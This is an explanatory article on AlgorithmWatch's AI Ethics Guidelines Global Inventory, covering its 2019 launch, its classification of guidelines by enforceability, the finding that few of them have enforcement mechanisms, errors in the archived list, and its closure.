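# AlgorithmWatch's AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory

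## What the inventory is and how it was launched in 2019

The AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory is an online list of principles, codes of conduct and recommendations for the ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI). AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, opened it in April 2019. A year later, the organisation revised the categories and added a search function. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reports that the inventory held more than 160 documents. The database was last updated in April 2020, according to its start page. AlgorithmWatch stopped accepting submissions in April 2024 and now labels the database an archive (AlgorithmWatch, *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, 2020).

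Each time AlgorithmWatch has evaluated the inventory, it has found that hardly any of the documents include an enforcement mechanism. Its staff first reported this at the launch, based on an early list and before they had searched systematically, so the claim needs checking against the fuller search that followed later in 2019.

### AlgorithmWatch and automated decision-making

On an early page about itself, AlgorithmWatch names four founders: Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig. Spielkamp (2017), in *AlgorithmWatch*, described the group as a journalist, a data journalist, a data scientist and a philosopher who wanted to raise public attention in Europe. Since 2017 the organisation has been a gGmbH, a German limited company with charitable status. It was small when it began the inventory, and Kayser-Bril, in *The year the wrong Amazon burnt*, reported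 that the team grew from 7 to 13 people over 2019. By June 2026 it had 26 employees and interns, according to its *Transparency & Governance reporting*. The organisation also publishes its charter, accounts and main funders there, under a voluntary commitment of Transparency International Germany that it has signed. Its accountants or auditor monitor whether it complies, which is the kind of oversight it would look for in other organisations' pledges.

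Its subject is automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people. AlgorithmWatch prefers this term for much of what others call AI. *Ethics and algorithmic processes for decision making and decision support* (Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp, 2017) gives everyday examples: a car that brakes in case of danger, software that decides whether someone is eligible for a bank loan, "predictive policing", and systems that support decisions about releasing people from prison.

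AlgorithmWatch's *The ADM Manifesto*, in which ADM still stands for "algorithmic decision making", divides the process into steps. People design procedures for gathering data, gather it, and design algorithms to analyse it. The algorithms then interpret the results using a human-defined model and act automatically according to a human-defined decision-making model. Because humans make choices at nearly every step, two of the manifesto's five theses hold that ADM is never neutral and that its creators are responsible for its results. Another thesis gives democratic societies a duty to make ADM intelligible through a mix of technologies, regulation and "suitable oversight institutions". Given these views, AlgorithmWatch was likely to ask who would enforce an ethics guideline.

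Lists and surveys were already part of AlgorithmWatch's work. In January 2019 it published *Automating Society*, a report on automated decision-making (ADM) in twelve European countries. It released *Atlas der Automatisierung* (2019), which covers ADM in Germany, in the same month as the inventory.

### What counts as an AI ethics guideline

In the inventory, an AI ethics guideline is a document, other than an adopted law, about how people ought to build or use AI or ADM systems. AlgorithmWatch left out laws because they are binding by definition, and the inventory sorts its entries by whether the issuer can secure compliance. Since 2020, the classes have been binding agreements, voluntary commitments and recommendations. Most entries are soft law, meaning rules or principles that create no legal obligation. Soft law can still be enforced. For example, a professional association can suspend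 a member who breaks its code, and the issuer of a certificate can revoke it.

The issuers of the documents include companies, governments, trade unions, professional associations, universities and bodies such as the United Nations. In an essay published with the 2020 version, Sebastian Gießler and Leonard Haas placed most of the documents closer to business ethics than to machine ethics, as attempts to weigh commercial interests against principles of right action and to achieve a use of AI that society will accept. The documents have little to do with machine ethics, which covers questions such as whether a machine could make its own moral judgements.

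Veronika Thiel ran AlgorithmWatch's systematic search for guidelines from May 2019. In *Viel Lärm um Wenig* ("much ado about little"), she reported finding commitments, principles and guidelines, but also recommendations, declarations, white papers, a framework, a directive, a "consideration" and three oaths. She concluded that the entries were hard to categorise clearly.

### Why a list was useful in early 2019

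Most of these documents were new. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's survey of 84 guidelines, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), dated 88 per cent of them to after 2016. In 2018, Google and the software company SAP published principles, and a select committee of the British House of Lords issued a long report on AI. Individuals tried to keep lists of such documents. The roboticist Alan Winfield had listed the principles published before December 2017 on his blog. Sixteen months later he needed a supplement, *An Updated Round Up of Ethical Principles of Robotics and AI* (Winfield, 2019), in which he too asked readers to point out what he had missed.

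Such lists did not form a full catalogue. Guidelines are "grey literature", which organisations publish on their own websites and scholarly databases do not index. Jobin and colleagues noted the "absence of a unified database" and had to design their own search. They started from four web pages that collected links, which yielded only 27 of their final 84 documents. They found the rest through search engines, by following references, and by monitoring new publications until 23 April 2019.

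The European Union was meanwhile finishing its own guidelines. In June 2018, the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group released a draft in December 2018 and the final text in April 2019. SCL's notice of the publication, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), is dated 8 April.

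AlgorithmWatch published an English translation of *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta's critical report on how the group had worked. They counted 23 company representatives among the 52 experts, or 26 with the lobbying associations, compared with four ethics specialists and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Thomas Metzinger, an ethics researcher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, told them that he and a colleague had been asked to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their candidates included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and automated identification by face recognition. Industry members pressed for the term to be removed, and the final version uses "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Metzinger still called the guidelines, which are not binding, the best document on the subject anywhere. He used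 "ethics washing" to describe a wider practice in which companies join a debate about ethics to delay or prevent legislation.

### The launch

AlgorithmWatch launched the inventory in 2019 to map frameworks for automated decision-making (ADM) systems. In *Launch of our ‘AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory’*, it called the regulation of these systems "hotly disputed" and noted a flurry of frameworks in recent months from governments, supranational bodies, companies and civil society.

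The staff called the overview an incomplete "starting point" and a work in progress. They assumed that many more guidelines existed, which they had missed either because they lacked the language skills to find them or because the issuers had not announced them widely. The language gap affects any later claim about where guidelines come from, because a team that reads mainly German and English will tend to find documents from countries that publish in those languages. Anybody could submit further examples through a form on the inventory's page.

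The exact day of the launch is uncertain. The announcement links to the report on the EU's final guidelines, so it dates from 8 April or later unless someone added the link afterwards. *News & Events*, a list of press coverage kept by the engineers' association IEEE, includes the German version under April 2019 but gives no day. The number of documents at launch is also uncertain, but it must have been fewer than 83, because AlgorithmWatch wrote later that year that contributions from readers had brought the inventory to 83 entries.

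### The first observations

According to AlgorithmWatch's project page, *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, all of the first documents included similar principles on transparency, equality and non-discrimination, accountability, and safety. Some added that AI should benefit society or protect human rights. "All" was probably too strong, or true only of a small collection, since Jobin and colleagues found no principle shared by all 84 of their documents.

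Two other observations also seem to reflect how early the list was. Apart from around ten documents and some undated ones, everything in the inventory came from 2018 or 2019. Yet the references in Jobin and colleagues' survey include more than thirty guidelines and reports from 2017 or before, so AlgorithmWatch had either missed some earlier documents or counted fewer kinds of document. The staff also wrote that coalitions and institutions such as universities had developed most of the frameworks and then invited companies and individuals to sign them, and that only a few companies had written their own. By October 2019, however, Thiel counted 24 private-sector issuers out of 95, compared with 25 from civil society, although the 24 include industry partnerships as well as single firms.

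The staff observed that the great majority of the documents were statements, such as a promise to ensure that data sets are free of bias. Few contained recommendations or examples of how to put a principle into practice. Almost all were voluntary commitments, and only three or four gave any sign of an oversight or enforcement mechanism.

That last figure has an obvious weakness, because many guidelines come from bodies with no power over the people they address. An international conference of data protection commissioners, for example, cannot punish the companies it instructs, so it makes little sense to fault it for the lack of sanctions. Thiel addressed this in her later search, which had reached 109 entries by October 2019. She first asked which issuers could impose rules on themselves or others, and found 54 of the 95. These were the companies, governments, industry associations and professional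 associations. She then looked at what each document was called, because she did not want to accuse a firm of breaking a promise it had never made. A self-commitment or an oath suggested an obligation, while "principles" or "guidelines" were closer to a declaration of intent. Google's research department, for instance, had published ethical principles for software development without calling on anyone to follow them.

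This left 32 entries that should have had some mechanism. Thiel found a clear one in three of them (9 per cent). Four more mentioned an oversight structure whose authority was unclear, and the other 25 had nothing. Even on this fairer comparison, only 22 per cent had at least a partial mechanism. AlgorithmWatch's early impression held up with a larger list and a stricter question, but its remark about companies did not.

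Thiel's method depends on what issuers make public, and some organisations may have internal procedures that outsiders cannot see. For 12 entries, mainly from companies and industry associations, she could not tell whether the document was binding. One was the Association for Computing Machinery's statement on algorithmic transparency. The association might be expected to hold its members to its standards, but it had published nothing to indicate that it did so in this case. Thiel called her figures preliminary and admitted that the boundaries were blurred.

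### Window-dressing, with a concession

AlgorithmWatch said it could not offer a comprehensive analysis of the guidelines and doubted that anyone ever would, since IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* alone is 290 pages long and the comments on the EU's draft guidelines run to 650 pages. It still took the absence of internal enforcement or governance mechanisms to mean that there was a lot of "virtue signalling" and little effort at enforcement.

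AlgorithmWatch conceded that when a company or public administration vows to follow ethics guidelines, the vow "is not meaningless", because advocacy organisations, academics and its own employees can try to hold it to account. But AlgorithmWatch also argued that if an organisation commits itself to guidelines without setting up any governance mechanism, observers may justifiably assume that the guidelines are "mere window-dressing", and the burden of proof lies with the organisation.

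The evidence supports the claim about the burden of proof better than the charge of "virtue signalling". That charge is about motive, which a missing mechanism cannot establish. Most of the documents were little more than a year old, and an honest company might publish its principles first and build the procedures afterwards. The claim about the burden of proof requires only that outsiders cannot tell a sincere pledge from an empty one by reading it, and that the organisation is better placed to show which it is.

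Thiel wrote that companies can always say they are still working on implementation, but that this is a good answer only if ethics in software is new. She pointed out that corporate social responsibility had long required firms to avoid discrimination and protect privacy, and that the UN Global Compact, a set of principles for business, dated from 1999. Her explanation was that profit still ranked far above ethics, and that even well-meaning start-ups faced pressure from investors who wanted quick returns.

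AlgorithmWatch's observations show a problem with this concession. Outsiders can hold an organisation to a pledge only if they can tell when it has been broken. Critics can quote a bare promise of unbiased data, but they have no way to test whether it has been kept. The EU guidelines were better in this respect, although they had no legal force. They call for an assessment of effects on fundamental rights before development starts, as Klöver and Fanta noted, and a critic can at least ask to see that assessment.

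Thiel's example of Apple suggests that a general pledge has little effect in practice. Apple belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry alliance whose tenets commit members to work to protect the privacy of individuals. Apple employees nevertheless listened to what users said to Siri, the company's voice assistant, for quality control. The terms of use mentioned this, but users had never explicitly agreed to it. By Thiel's account, Apple changed the practice only after a public outcry and the threat of a class action, and had evidently felt no need to adjust its conduct to the tenets before then.

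## How the guidelines were classified and what the 2020 count found

Thiel had found that the documents' own names varied too much to provide clear categories. When Leonard Haas and Sebastian Gießler revised the inventory in April 2020, they instead asked whether the organisation that wrote a guideline could make anyone comply with it. They presented the result on 28 April in the article on "paper tigers", for which Thiel did additional research. Readers could now search and filter the list, which included each document's issuer, country, sector and class, and usually its year.

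### The three classes

AlgorithmWatch defines a binding agreement as a guideline whose issuer has the means or processes to penalise non-compliance. The staff were thinking mainly of governments and professional associations, but they also included revocable certificates and companies with a structure for enforcing their own rules. A voluntary commitment is a clear guideline that an organisation or individual agrees to follow, but that does not specify what happens if they don't. Codes of conduct and oaths are the usual examples. In a recommendation, the issuer addresses other actors or demands measures it cannot carry out itself. Examples include an NGO's list of demands and an expert panel's report of its results.

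A document's title does not determine its class. For example, the inventory lists the British health department's code of conduct for data-driven technology as a recommendation, presumably because the department wrote it for others to follow.

The inventory leaves out adopted laws because they are all binding, which would have made these classes redundant. AlgorithmWatch also saw little use in comparing a company's guidelines with laws that had already passed, and considered the documents that accompany and influence legislation more relevant. The inventory therefore includes the European Parliament's 2017 report on civil law rules for robotics and the 2019 opinion of the German government's Data Ethics Commission, both classed as recommendations.

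AlgorithmWatch points out that the classes don't measure ethical quality. A trivial code would count as a binding agreement if a company enforced it. The Toronto Declaration, by Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now, counts as a recommendation regardless of how good its content is, because neither organisation can compel governments or companies to follow it.

### Four entries, step by step

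The Canadian government has three entries dated 2019. AlgorithmWatch classifies the government's white paper on responsible AI as a recommendation, its statement on the responsible use of AI as a voluntary commitment, and its Directive on Automated Decision-Making as a binding agreement. Haas and Gießler evidently classified each document separately, even when several came from the same issuer.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) applies to software that federal departments use to make or recommend administrative decisions about people. Before putting a system into production, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a structured estimate of the risks, and publish the results. The assessment assigns the system to one of four levels. At the lower two, software may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper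 two, a human must make the final decision, and a system at the highest level also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee responsible for federal administration. If a department does not comply, the board can take any measure allowed by the Financial Administration Act that it considers appropriate. The directive therefore meets the definition, because its issuer has authority over the people it addresses and a stated power to act against them.

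The example also shows that a binding agreement can be hard to distinguish from a law. The board issued the directive under section 7 of the same act, so although the inventory does not include laws, one of its clearest enforceable guidelines gets its force from a statute.

Haas and Gießler could judge only the powers, because the deadline for compliance was 1 April 2020, four weeks before their article appeared. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, published in The Conversation, later reported that departments had published only 18 impact assessments. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still wanted to "increase and verify" compliance, and proposed that a senior official in each department confirm it in a signed report. The secretariat also proposed deleting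 the clause on consequences, saying that a broader policy already covered them.

Publishing information about a system may not be enough to hold a department to account either. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 409 systems in Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025, and found that the descriptions emphasised technical function and left out much of the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems require. The study covers the register, not the directive, but it gives a reason to distinguish whether a rule can be enforced from what effect it has.

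The AI principles of Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, are harder to classify as "binding". When it published them in October 2018, Telefónica (2018) described them as rules for all its markets, approved by its executive committee and extending to partners and suppliers. That alone would make them a voluntary commitment. The argument for "binding" is based on the company's procedure for applying them, which *Towards organizational guidelines for the responsible use of AI* (2020) describes. Employees who design, develop or buy an AI system fill in an online questionnaire on each principle. They can take a possible problem to a colleague designated as a "Responsible AI Champion". If the two cannot resolve it, the problem goes to a multidisciplinary team of experts, and after that to the company's Responsible Business Office.

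This comes close to the internal structure that AlgorithmWatch had in mind, although the account mentions no penalty and no way for a customer to complain. The structure was also still developing. Telefónica's *We have updated our artificial intelligence principles* dates the approval of the company's AI governance model to 2023, three years after the inventory classed the principles as binding.

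AlgorithmWatch classed the OpenAI Charter, which the American AI developer published in 2018, as a voluntary commitment. The charter covers OpenAI's own conduct, so it is more than a recommendation, but the classification implies that Haas and Gießler found no stated consequence for breaking it. AlgorithmWatch listed OpenAI under civil society. The sector labels date from 2020, so any comparison between companies and other issuers should use them with care.

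The Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, seems the easiest of the four to classify. The inventory lists it as a recommendation, and Berlin Policy Journal described it as a non-binding document that six countries outside the organisation had also embraced. The journal also reported that the G20, the group of large economies, based its own, narrower AI principles on the OECD's text in June 2019, yet the inventory lists those as a voluntary commitment. Governments endorsed both sets of principles for themselves, with no penalty for breaking them. The difference in class seems to depend on whether one reads the OECD as advising its members or as speaking for them.

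### Where the classification is doubtful

AlgorithmWatch's definition of a binding agreement begins with the power to sanction, but one of its examples requires much less. A company qualifies if people can contact an ethics board or ombudsperson about a violation and that body "has at least powers to question the company's decision". Such a board gives complainants somewhere to go and might embarrass management into changing course, but management can still carry on as before. AlgorithmWatch puts a company with this kind of board in the same class as Canada's directive, although the Treasury Board can act against those who do not comply and the company's board may only be able to question them.

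The wording is also ambiguous, because AlgorithmWatch introduces the classes by asking whether an issuer has the means *and* processes to ensure compliance, but its definition requires means *or* processes. Under the looser version, a professional association could qualify just because it can expel members, even if it has never linked that power to its statement on AI.

This may explain how the inventory treats the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals. The inventory lists the ACM's statement on algorithmic transparency as a binding agreement, though Thiel had left its status open in 2019. AlgorithmWatch has added two further links to the entry but has not explained what resolved the doubt.

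The opposite happened with IEEE, the engineers' association. Thiel had expected its ethics initiative to be obligatory for members, because IEEE is a powerful body known for setting standards and membership brings duties. But all three IEEE documents in the inventory are classed as recommendations. The ethical guidelines of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computing society, are classed as a voluntary commitment. The inventory thus puts three membership societies for technical professionals in three different classes. Each classification may be correct, since a society can write one document as a rule for members and another as advice to the whole profession, but readers can't check because the list doesn't give reasons.

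Haas and Gießler nevertheless used IEEE as an example of failure. They wrote, without giving a source, that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement its guidelines, even though many of their engineers were IEEE members. This example does not fit well with Haas and Gießler's own classification. If the guidelines are recommendations, the three companies broke no commitment by ignoring them. An association can discipline a member engineer, but it has no authority over that engineer's employer. The example shows that IEEE's advice had little influence, which is a different problem from an issuer failing to enforce its own rules.

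The inventory's clearest error is its listing of Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) as a binding agreement from 2019. Google announced the council on 26 March of that year in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), with four meetings planned over the rest of the year. A note at the top of the announcement, dated 4 April, says Google was ending the council because it could not function as intended "in the current environment". Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019) confirmed the decision and mentioned a controversy over two of the eight members. The council had been gone for more than a year when Haas and Gießler published their classification.

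Even if the council had survived, it would have been a doubtful entry, because it was a group of people rather than a guideline. Its members were to discuss difficult questions arising under Google's AI principles, such as face recognition, and offer the company their perspectives. Walker described no complaints procedure and no power over Google's decisions. The principles that the council was meant to support have a separate entry as a voluntary commitment. If an advisory council were enough to make a guideline binding, the principles should have been in the higher class.

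AlgorithmWatch classifies a certificate as binding if it can be revoked, but it lists the quality seal of the Bundesverband KI, a German AI industry association, as a voluntary commitment. The association may have had no procedure for withdrawing the seal, or may not have published one.

The documents ranged from single pages of briefly outlined principles to detailed publications, and their issuers ranged from young start-ups to international organisations. Haas and Gießler acknowledged that the many purposes and fields of application led to "hybrids and combinations" that made distinct categories difficult. For example, a company might promise to test its own software and, in the same document, call on legislators to set standards. The inventory allows only one class per entry, so whoever classifies such a document has to decide which part matters more.

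### The count

According to Haas and Gießler, ten of more than 160 documents, about 6 per cent, had practical enforcement mechanisms. At the launch a year earlier, the staff had seen three or four. Between these two counts, Thiel found at least a partial mechanism in seven of 109 documents, also about 6 per cent. The share hardly changed between Thiel's count and the 2020 count, while the inventory grew by about half, though the two counts used slightly different tests.

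The uncertain cases could change the count of ten, but not the general finding. Removing ATEAC, if it was among the ten, would leave nine. *Ethical Frameworks* (2022), a blog post from the Austrian funding programme netidee, gave only eight binding agreements, alongside 44 voluntary commitments and 115 recommendations. Even if Haas and Gießler had missed as many mechanisms as they found, nearly 90% of the documents would still have had none.

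A more serious objection is that the ten are compared with a total that includes recommendations, many of whose issuers have no means of enforcing anything. Thiel had addressed this problem by restricting the comparison to 32 entries. A similar correction to netidee's figures, leaving out all recommendations, gives eight binding documents out of 52, or about 15 per cent, which is still low but more than double the share implied by the headline figure.

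However, the correction is too generous to governments, because some of them could have issued rules but chose to give advice. Haas and Gießler found that the private sector, governments and civil society were about equally represented. Companies relied heavily on voluntary commitments, while state actors mainly made recommendations for administrative bodies. In many documents, the issuers described their text as merely a proposal or an aid to orientation.

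Companies have a reason to prefer voluntary commitments, since they get credit for a promise without setting a penalty for breaking it. The same pattern is more surprising among governments, because a ministry often has authority over the offices it advises, as the Canadian example shows. In October 2019, Thiel found 18 government issuers, and only Canada's Treasury Board had gone beyond a proposal. She also noted that governments could require companies to follow certain ethical rules if they wanted to sell software to the state.

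Most of the documents came from wealthy OECD countries, and the overwhelming majority from Europe and the United States. Haas and Gießler wrote that voices from the global South were so far poorly represented. The archived list has one issuer in Africa, South Africa's Policy Action Network, and none in Latin America. This imbalance must partly reflect where guidelines were being written, but the revision did nothing to close the language gap staff had admitted at the launch. The finding on geography is therefore weaker than the finding on enforcement, which depends on reading the documents the team did find.

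### From the count to the "paper tigers"

Haas and Gießler concluded that most of the guidelines were vaguely worded and that issuers often combined principles without a clear idea of how to apply them. They considered such guidelines unsuitable as a tool against harmful uses of AI and said these would "probably fail" to prevent damage. They also asked whether a guideline that nobody can apply or enforce might be worse than none, and demanded that ethics guidelines be more than a PR tool.

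The count supports only part of this. It shows that few issuers had described a way to enforce their guidelines. Vagueness was not one of the categories, so that judgment rests on the authors' general impression of the texts. They also did not check whether any guideline had changed what developers did. "Probably" is a fair word for a prediction of this kind, but the title makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

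Thiel reached a similar conclusion in her German article, published in early 2020 in *FIfF-Kommunikation*, the journal of an association of computing professionals concerned with social responsibility. She suspected that companies were producing empty words, because there were so few oversight mechanisms. She wrote that it was easy to put together or copy some keywords on ethics and publish them on a website without any legal consequence.

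Thiel went further than Haas and Gießler in proposing what should replace weak guidelines. She argued that developers should assess risks from the design stage and, wherever software makes decisions that affect people's lives, give up agile methods, in which a team releases early versions and improves them in use. In her view, a program that predicts whether someone should go to prison or receive probation could have no beta version, and perhaps should not exist at all. She considered an "Ethics Inside" seal indispensable for these areas and could imagine regulation modelled on that of medical devices. Such outside checks would not depend on the issuers of guidelines being willing to police themselves.

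Gießler and Haas judged the same documents more patiently in the background essay that AlgorithmWatch published with the new database. The essay, whose title places ethics "between business lingo and politics", opens with a complaint by Elettra Bietti of Harvard Law School that technology companies had used the word "ethics" to fight regulation. Bietti distinguished this "ethics washing" from "ethics bashing", the dismissal of moral philosophy as too abstract and as opposed to political regulation. Gießler and Haas inferred that many people in technology no longer took the word seriously because overuse had made it meaningless to them.

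Gießler and Haas thought that companies used ethics in different ways. They cited a 2019 study by Ustek-Spilda and colleagues of people who develop connected devices. Some of these developers regarded ethical principles as an obstacle to innovation, others treated them as part of corporate compliance, and idealists saw the ethics built into their products as a market advantage. The same principles could therefore mean different things in different firms, and Gießler and Haas concluded that nobody can understand a guideline without knowing the organisation behind it. This also limits their own classification, since readers of the list learn little about an issuer beyond its name, country and sector.

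In the essay, Gießler and Haas mainly argued that guidelines have an "understated power". They used the German government's AI strategy as an example of the tension within such texts, because it promises both to strengthen German industry and to bring progress to citizens. They argued that such documents help to control an uncertain future by influencing research projects and methods and by shaping what people expect of a technology while it is still developing. Their evidence was that companies and institutions had begun to talk about algorithmic bias and fairness almost by default when they introduced AI systems.

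If that is right, a guideline can have effects without any sanction, and "paper tiger" is too dismissive a name for it. But the example is weak, because companies can talk about bias without reducing it, and the guidelines were not the only possible cause of that talk. Thiel mentions the scandals over discrimination in face recognition, which could equally have drawn companies' attention to the subject.

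## How the list grew, stopped and became an archive

Gießler and Haas also thought the increase in guidelines in 2019 and 2020 reflected this new interest in bias and fairness. The number of documents in the inventory did rise in its first year, but much of the rise came from better searching. The growth ended in April 2020, the month AlgorithmWatch published their essay.

### The totals

The earliest recorded total is 83, which AlgorithmWatch gave later in 2019. Thiel's 109 entries of that October were in a database not yet public, and readers could see only the entries up to June. AlgorithmWatch planned to release the new version in February 2020 but did so at the end of April, when Haas and Gießler put the number at more than 160.

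For this version, AlgorithmWatch's start page and database page give a total of 167 guidelines, while its "about" page gives 173. A year later, *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) gave 172, which matches neither total even though Spielkamp co-founded AlgorithmWatch.

Two counts of the entries support a total of 167. The figures that netidee published for the three classes in September 2022 add up to 167. A copy of AlgorithmWatch's list that a Queen Mary University of London project used in about early 2024 also has 167 entries, since its numbering runs to 168 but omits number 38.

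AlgorithmWatch has not explained the higher totals. Staff may have deleted some entries after writing the "about" page. They must have removed or merged at least one, because Thiel counted two entries from the software company Sage in October 2019 and the archive has only one. The difference hardly affects the findings, because the eight binding agreements make up just under 5 per cent of the list whether it has 167 entries or 173.

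Between October 2019 and April 2020, the list gained 58 entries. Only eight entries in the archive are dated 2020, so at least 50 of the additions were older or undated. Some may have come out in the last weeks of 2019, but many must have been documents that the earlier search had missed. The archive has 50 entries from 2018 and 50 from 2019, so there is no sign that issuers were publishing faster in 2019, though the 23 undated entries could change that comparison a little.

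Government documents account for a large part of the growth. Thiel had found 18 government issuers, and the archive has about 40. The number of private-sector issuers rose only from 24 to just over 30. Part of this difference may come from the staff changing how they assigned issuers to sectors.

### How entries came in

Some entries came through the online form and others from Thiel's own search. According to AlgorithmWatch, Thiel, Haas and Gießler evaluated the submissions and maintained the database. AlgorithmWatch thanks 28 contributors by name, including Katharina Zweig, another of its founders, "and many more".

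The list does not show who proposed each document. This would be useful to know because an open form allows issuers to submit their own guidelines, and those that want publicity have a reason to do so. AlgorithmWatch also doesn't say how many submissions its staff rejected, and the only criterion it gives is that adopted laws are excluded. Readers therefore can't tell whether a missing document was rejected or unknown to the staff.

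### The closure notice

In a short closure notice, AlgorithmWatch says that it created the inventory with its own resources, "without any dedicated funding", and can no longer maintain it. It also says that efforts to crowdsource the inventory "have failed" and that the repository will stay online as an archive. On the former submission page, AlgorithmWatch still invites people to email corrections to existing entries.

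AlgorithmWatch last updated the list in April 2020, long before the notice. The form stayed open until April 2024, but the published list did not grow in those four years. The outside copies are consistent with this, since the Queen Mary copy has the same number of entries in each class as netidee reported in 2022.

AlgorithmWatch has not said how many submissions arrived in those four years, whether anybody evaluated them, or what its crowdsourcing efforts involved. The recorded reasons are a lack of money and the failure to get others to do the work. The inventory had depended on outside contributors from the start, but proposing one document is much less work than checking and classifying other people's proposals.

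Visitors could easily think the list is current. The start page still has the words "currently includes 167 guidelines", and there is a prompt below the entries to submit anything missing, although submissions are closed. In its 2022 post, netidee wrote that more than 160 guidelines "exist", as if the list, by then more than two years old, included every guideline in the world. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory of technology projects, still marks the inventory as "Active" in an entry last modified in July 2026.

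### A recount of the archive

Saved copies of the database page can list as few as 157 entries, even though the heading says "167 guidelines". The other ten are in the Queen Mary copy of AlgorithmWatch's list and include principles from the Chinese government and Singapore's financial regulator. The table gives a new count of all 167 entries, using AlgorithmWatch's own labels for class and sector.

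| Sector | Binding agreement | Voluntary commitment | Recommendation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 3 | 3 | 36 | 42 |
| Private sector | 4 | 22 | 15 | 41 |
| Civil society | 0 | 6 | 33 | 39 |
| Academia | 0 | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| All others | 1 | 8 | 17 | 26 |
| Total | 8 | 44 | 115 | 167 |

The last group combines eight entries from industry associations, eight from professional associations, four from international organisations, one from a religious institution (the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life) and five that AlgorithmWatch labels "other".

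These figures bear out what Haas and Gießler wrote about the balance between the sectors and the kind of document that each prefers.

The private sector also has four of the eight binding agreements, more than AlgorithmWatch's criticism of companies would suggest. But the four are weak examples. They are Google's defunct advisory council, Telefónica's principles, whose status is debatable, and two entries named ADEL and "reputable AI". The three government documents are Canada's directive, an "advisory statement" on research ethics from the National Research Council Canada, and White House guidance on regulating AI applications. The Association for Computing Machinery's statement is the eighth.

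That leaves the archive with two fewer than the ten documents in which Haas and Gießler had found practical enforcement mechanisms. So at least two of the ten must be in another class or have left the list, and readers can't identify them from the labels.

The United States has 44 entries and Europe has 75, including those labelled "European Union". Together they make up 71 per cent of the list. Another 25 are "international". Within Europe, Germany has 20 entries, the United Kingdom 19, France eight and Spain one. German organisations may have written more guidelines, but the staff's limited range of languages may also have affected the counts.

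One of the few exceptions is a declaration with a Spanish title from IA Latam, evidently a Latin American organisation. It is among the ten entries in the Queen Mary copy. AlgorithmWatch lists it as international, so a search by country finds no Latin American issuer.

### Duplicates, doubtful entries and wrong dates

Three documents appear twice. A policy paper on machine learning has one entry under "Internet Society" and another under "The Internet Society". The Villani report, which advised the French government on its AI strategy, appears under both "Mission Villani" and the misspelled "French Strategy for Artifical Intelligence". A paper on AI and gender is listed once under W20, a women's group attached to the G20, and once under the Web Foundation, with a different country each time. Without the duplicates, the inventory has 164 documents.

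Some entries are not obviously guidelines. The clearest example is a 2019 New York Times article, "Seeking Ground Rules for A.I.", which the inventory lists as a private-sector recommendation. A newspaper article can contain recommendations, but this label suggests that the newspaper issued guidance as a company. The list also includes a research agenda from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the US government's strategic plan for AI research. Such documents may discuss ethics at length, but they mainly set out what researchers should study or what a government should fund.

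Several dates are wrong or inconsistent. The inventory dates a report on robotics ethics to 2010, but COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, published it in 2017. The error makes the report appear to be one of the two oldest documents in the inventory, alongside the British research council's principles of robotics. The Canadian advisory statement has 2017 in its title and 2019 in the year field. The entry for the EU's expert group has the title of the 2018 draft but the year of the final version.

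Other surveys could have filled some of the gaps. The ethics policy of the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines has no year in the inventory, but Jobin and colleagues dated it to 31 August 2015. They also listed Sage as a British company, whereas AlgorithmWatch put it in the United States.

The sector labels are less reliable than the classes. UNESCO's three entries are labelled "international organisation", "intergovernmental organisation" and, for its preliminary study on AI ethics, "civil society". AlgorithmWatch treats the British, French and Norwegian data protection authorities as government, but puts the international conference of such authorities under professional associations and the German conference under "other". It also assigns a Council of Europe document to the European Union, which is a separate organisation. Anyone who uses the filters to compare sectors or countries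 will miss some documents and wrongly include others.

Most of these mistakes matter little for the main findings. All three duplicates are recommendations, so the number of binding agreements stays at eight. The split between sectors also stays fairly even. Government has 43 documents, the private sector 41 and civil society 35 if one removes the duplicates and the newspaper article, counts the two conferences as government, moves UNESCO's study to the international organisations and treats OpenAI as a company. The errors are a bigger problem for anyone studying a small group, such as the archive's five documents from before 2015, one of which is the misdated UNESCO report.

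### What the archive lacks

The most important omission is probably the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. UNESCO (2021) presented it as the first global agreement on the subject. The text calls for ethical impact assessments and human accountability, and rules out social scoring and mass surveillance. AlgorithmWatch lists UNESCO's preliminary study of 2019 but stopped updating the inventory before the Recommendation existed. The inventory has few entries from countries outside Europe and North America, so an agreement among governments from every region would have added substantially to it.

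The Queen Mary project had to add newer texts to the list, including the communiqué from the British AI summit in November 2023. It also added the EU's AI Act, which AlgorithmWatch would have left out because it is an adopted law.

Company guidelines have also changed. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the code ranks human control above capability and requires models to accept being shut down. The archive has four Microsoft documents, none dated later than 2019. Existing entries can go out of date, as Telefónica's did when the company revised its principles.

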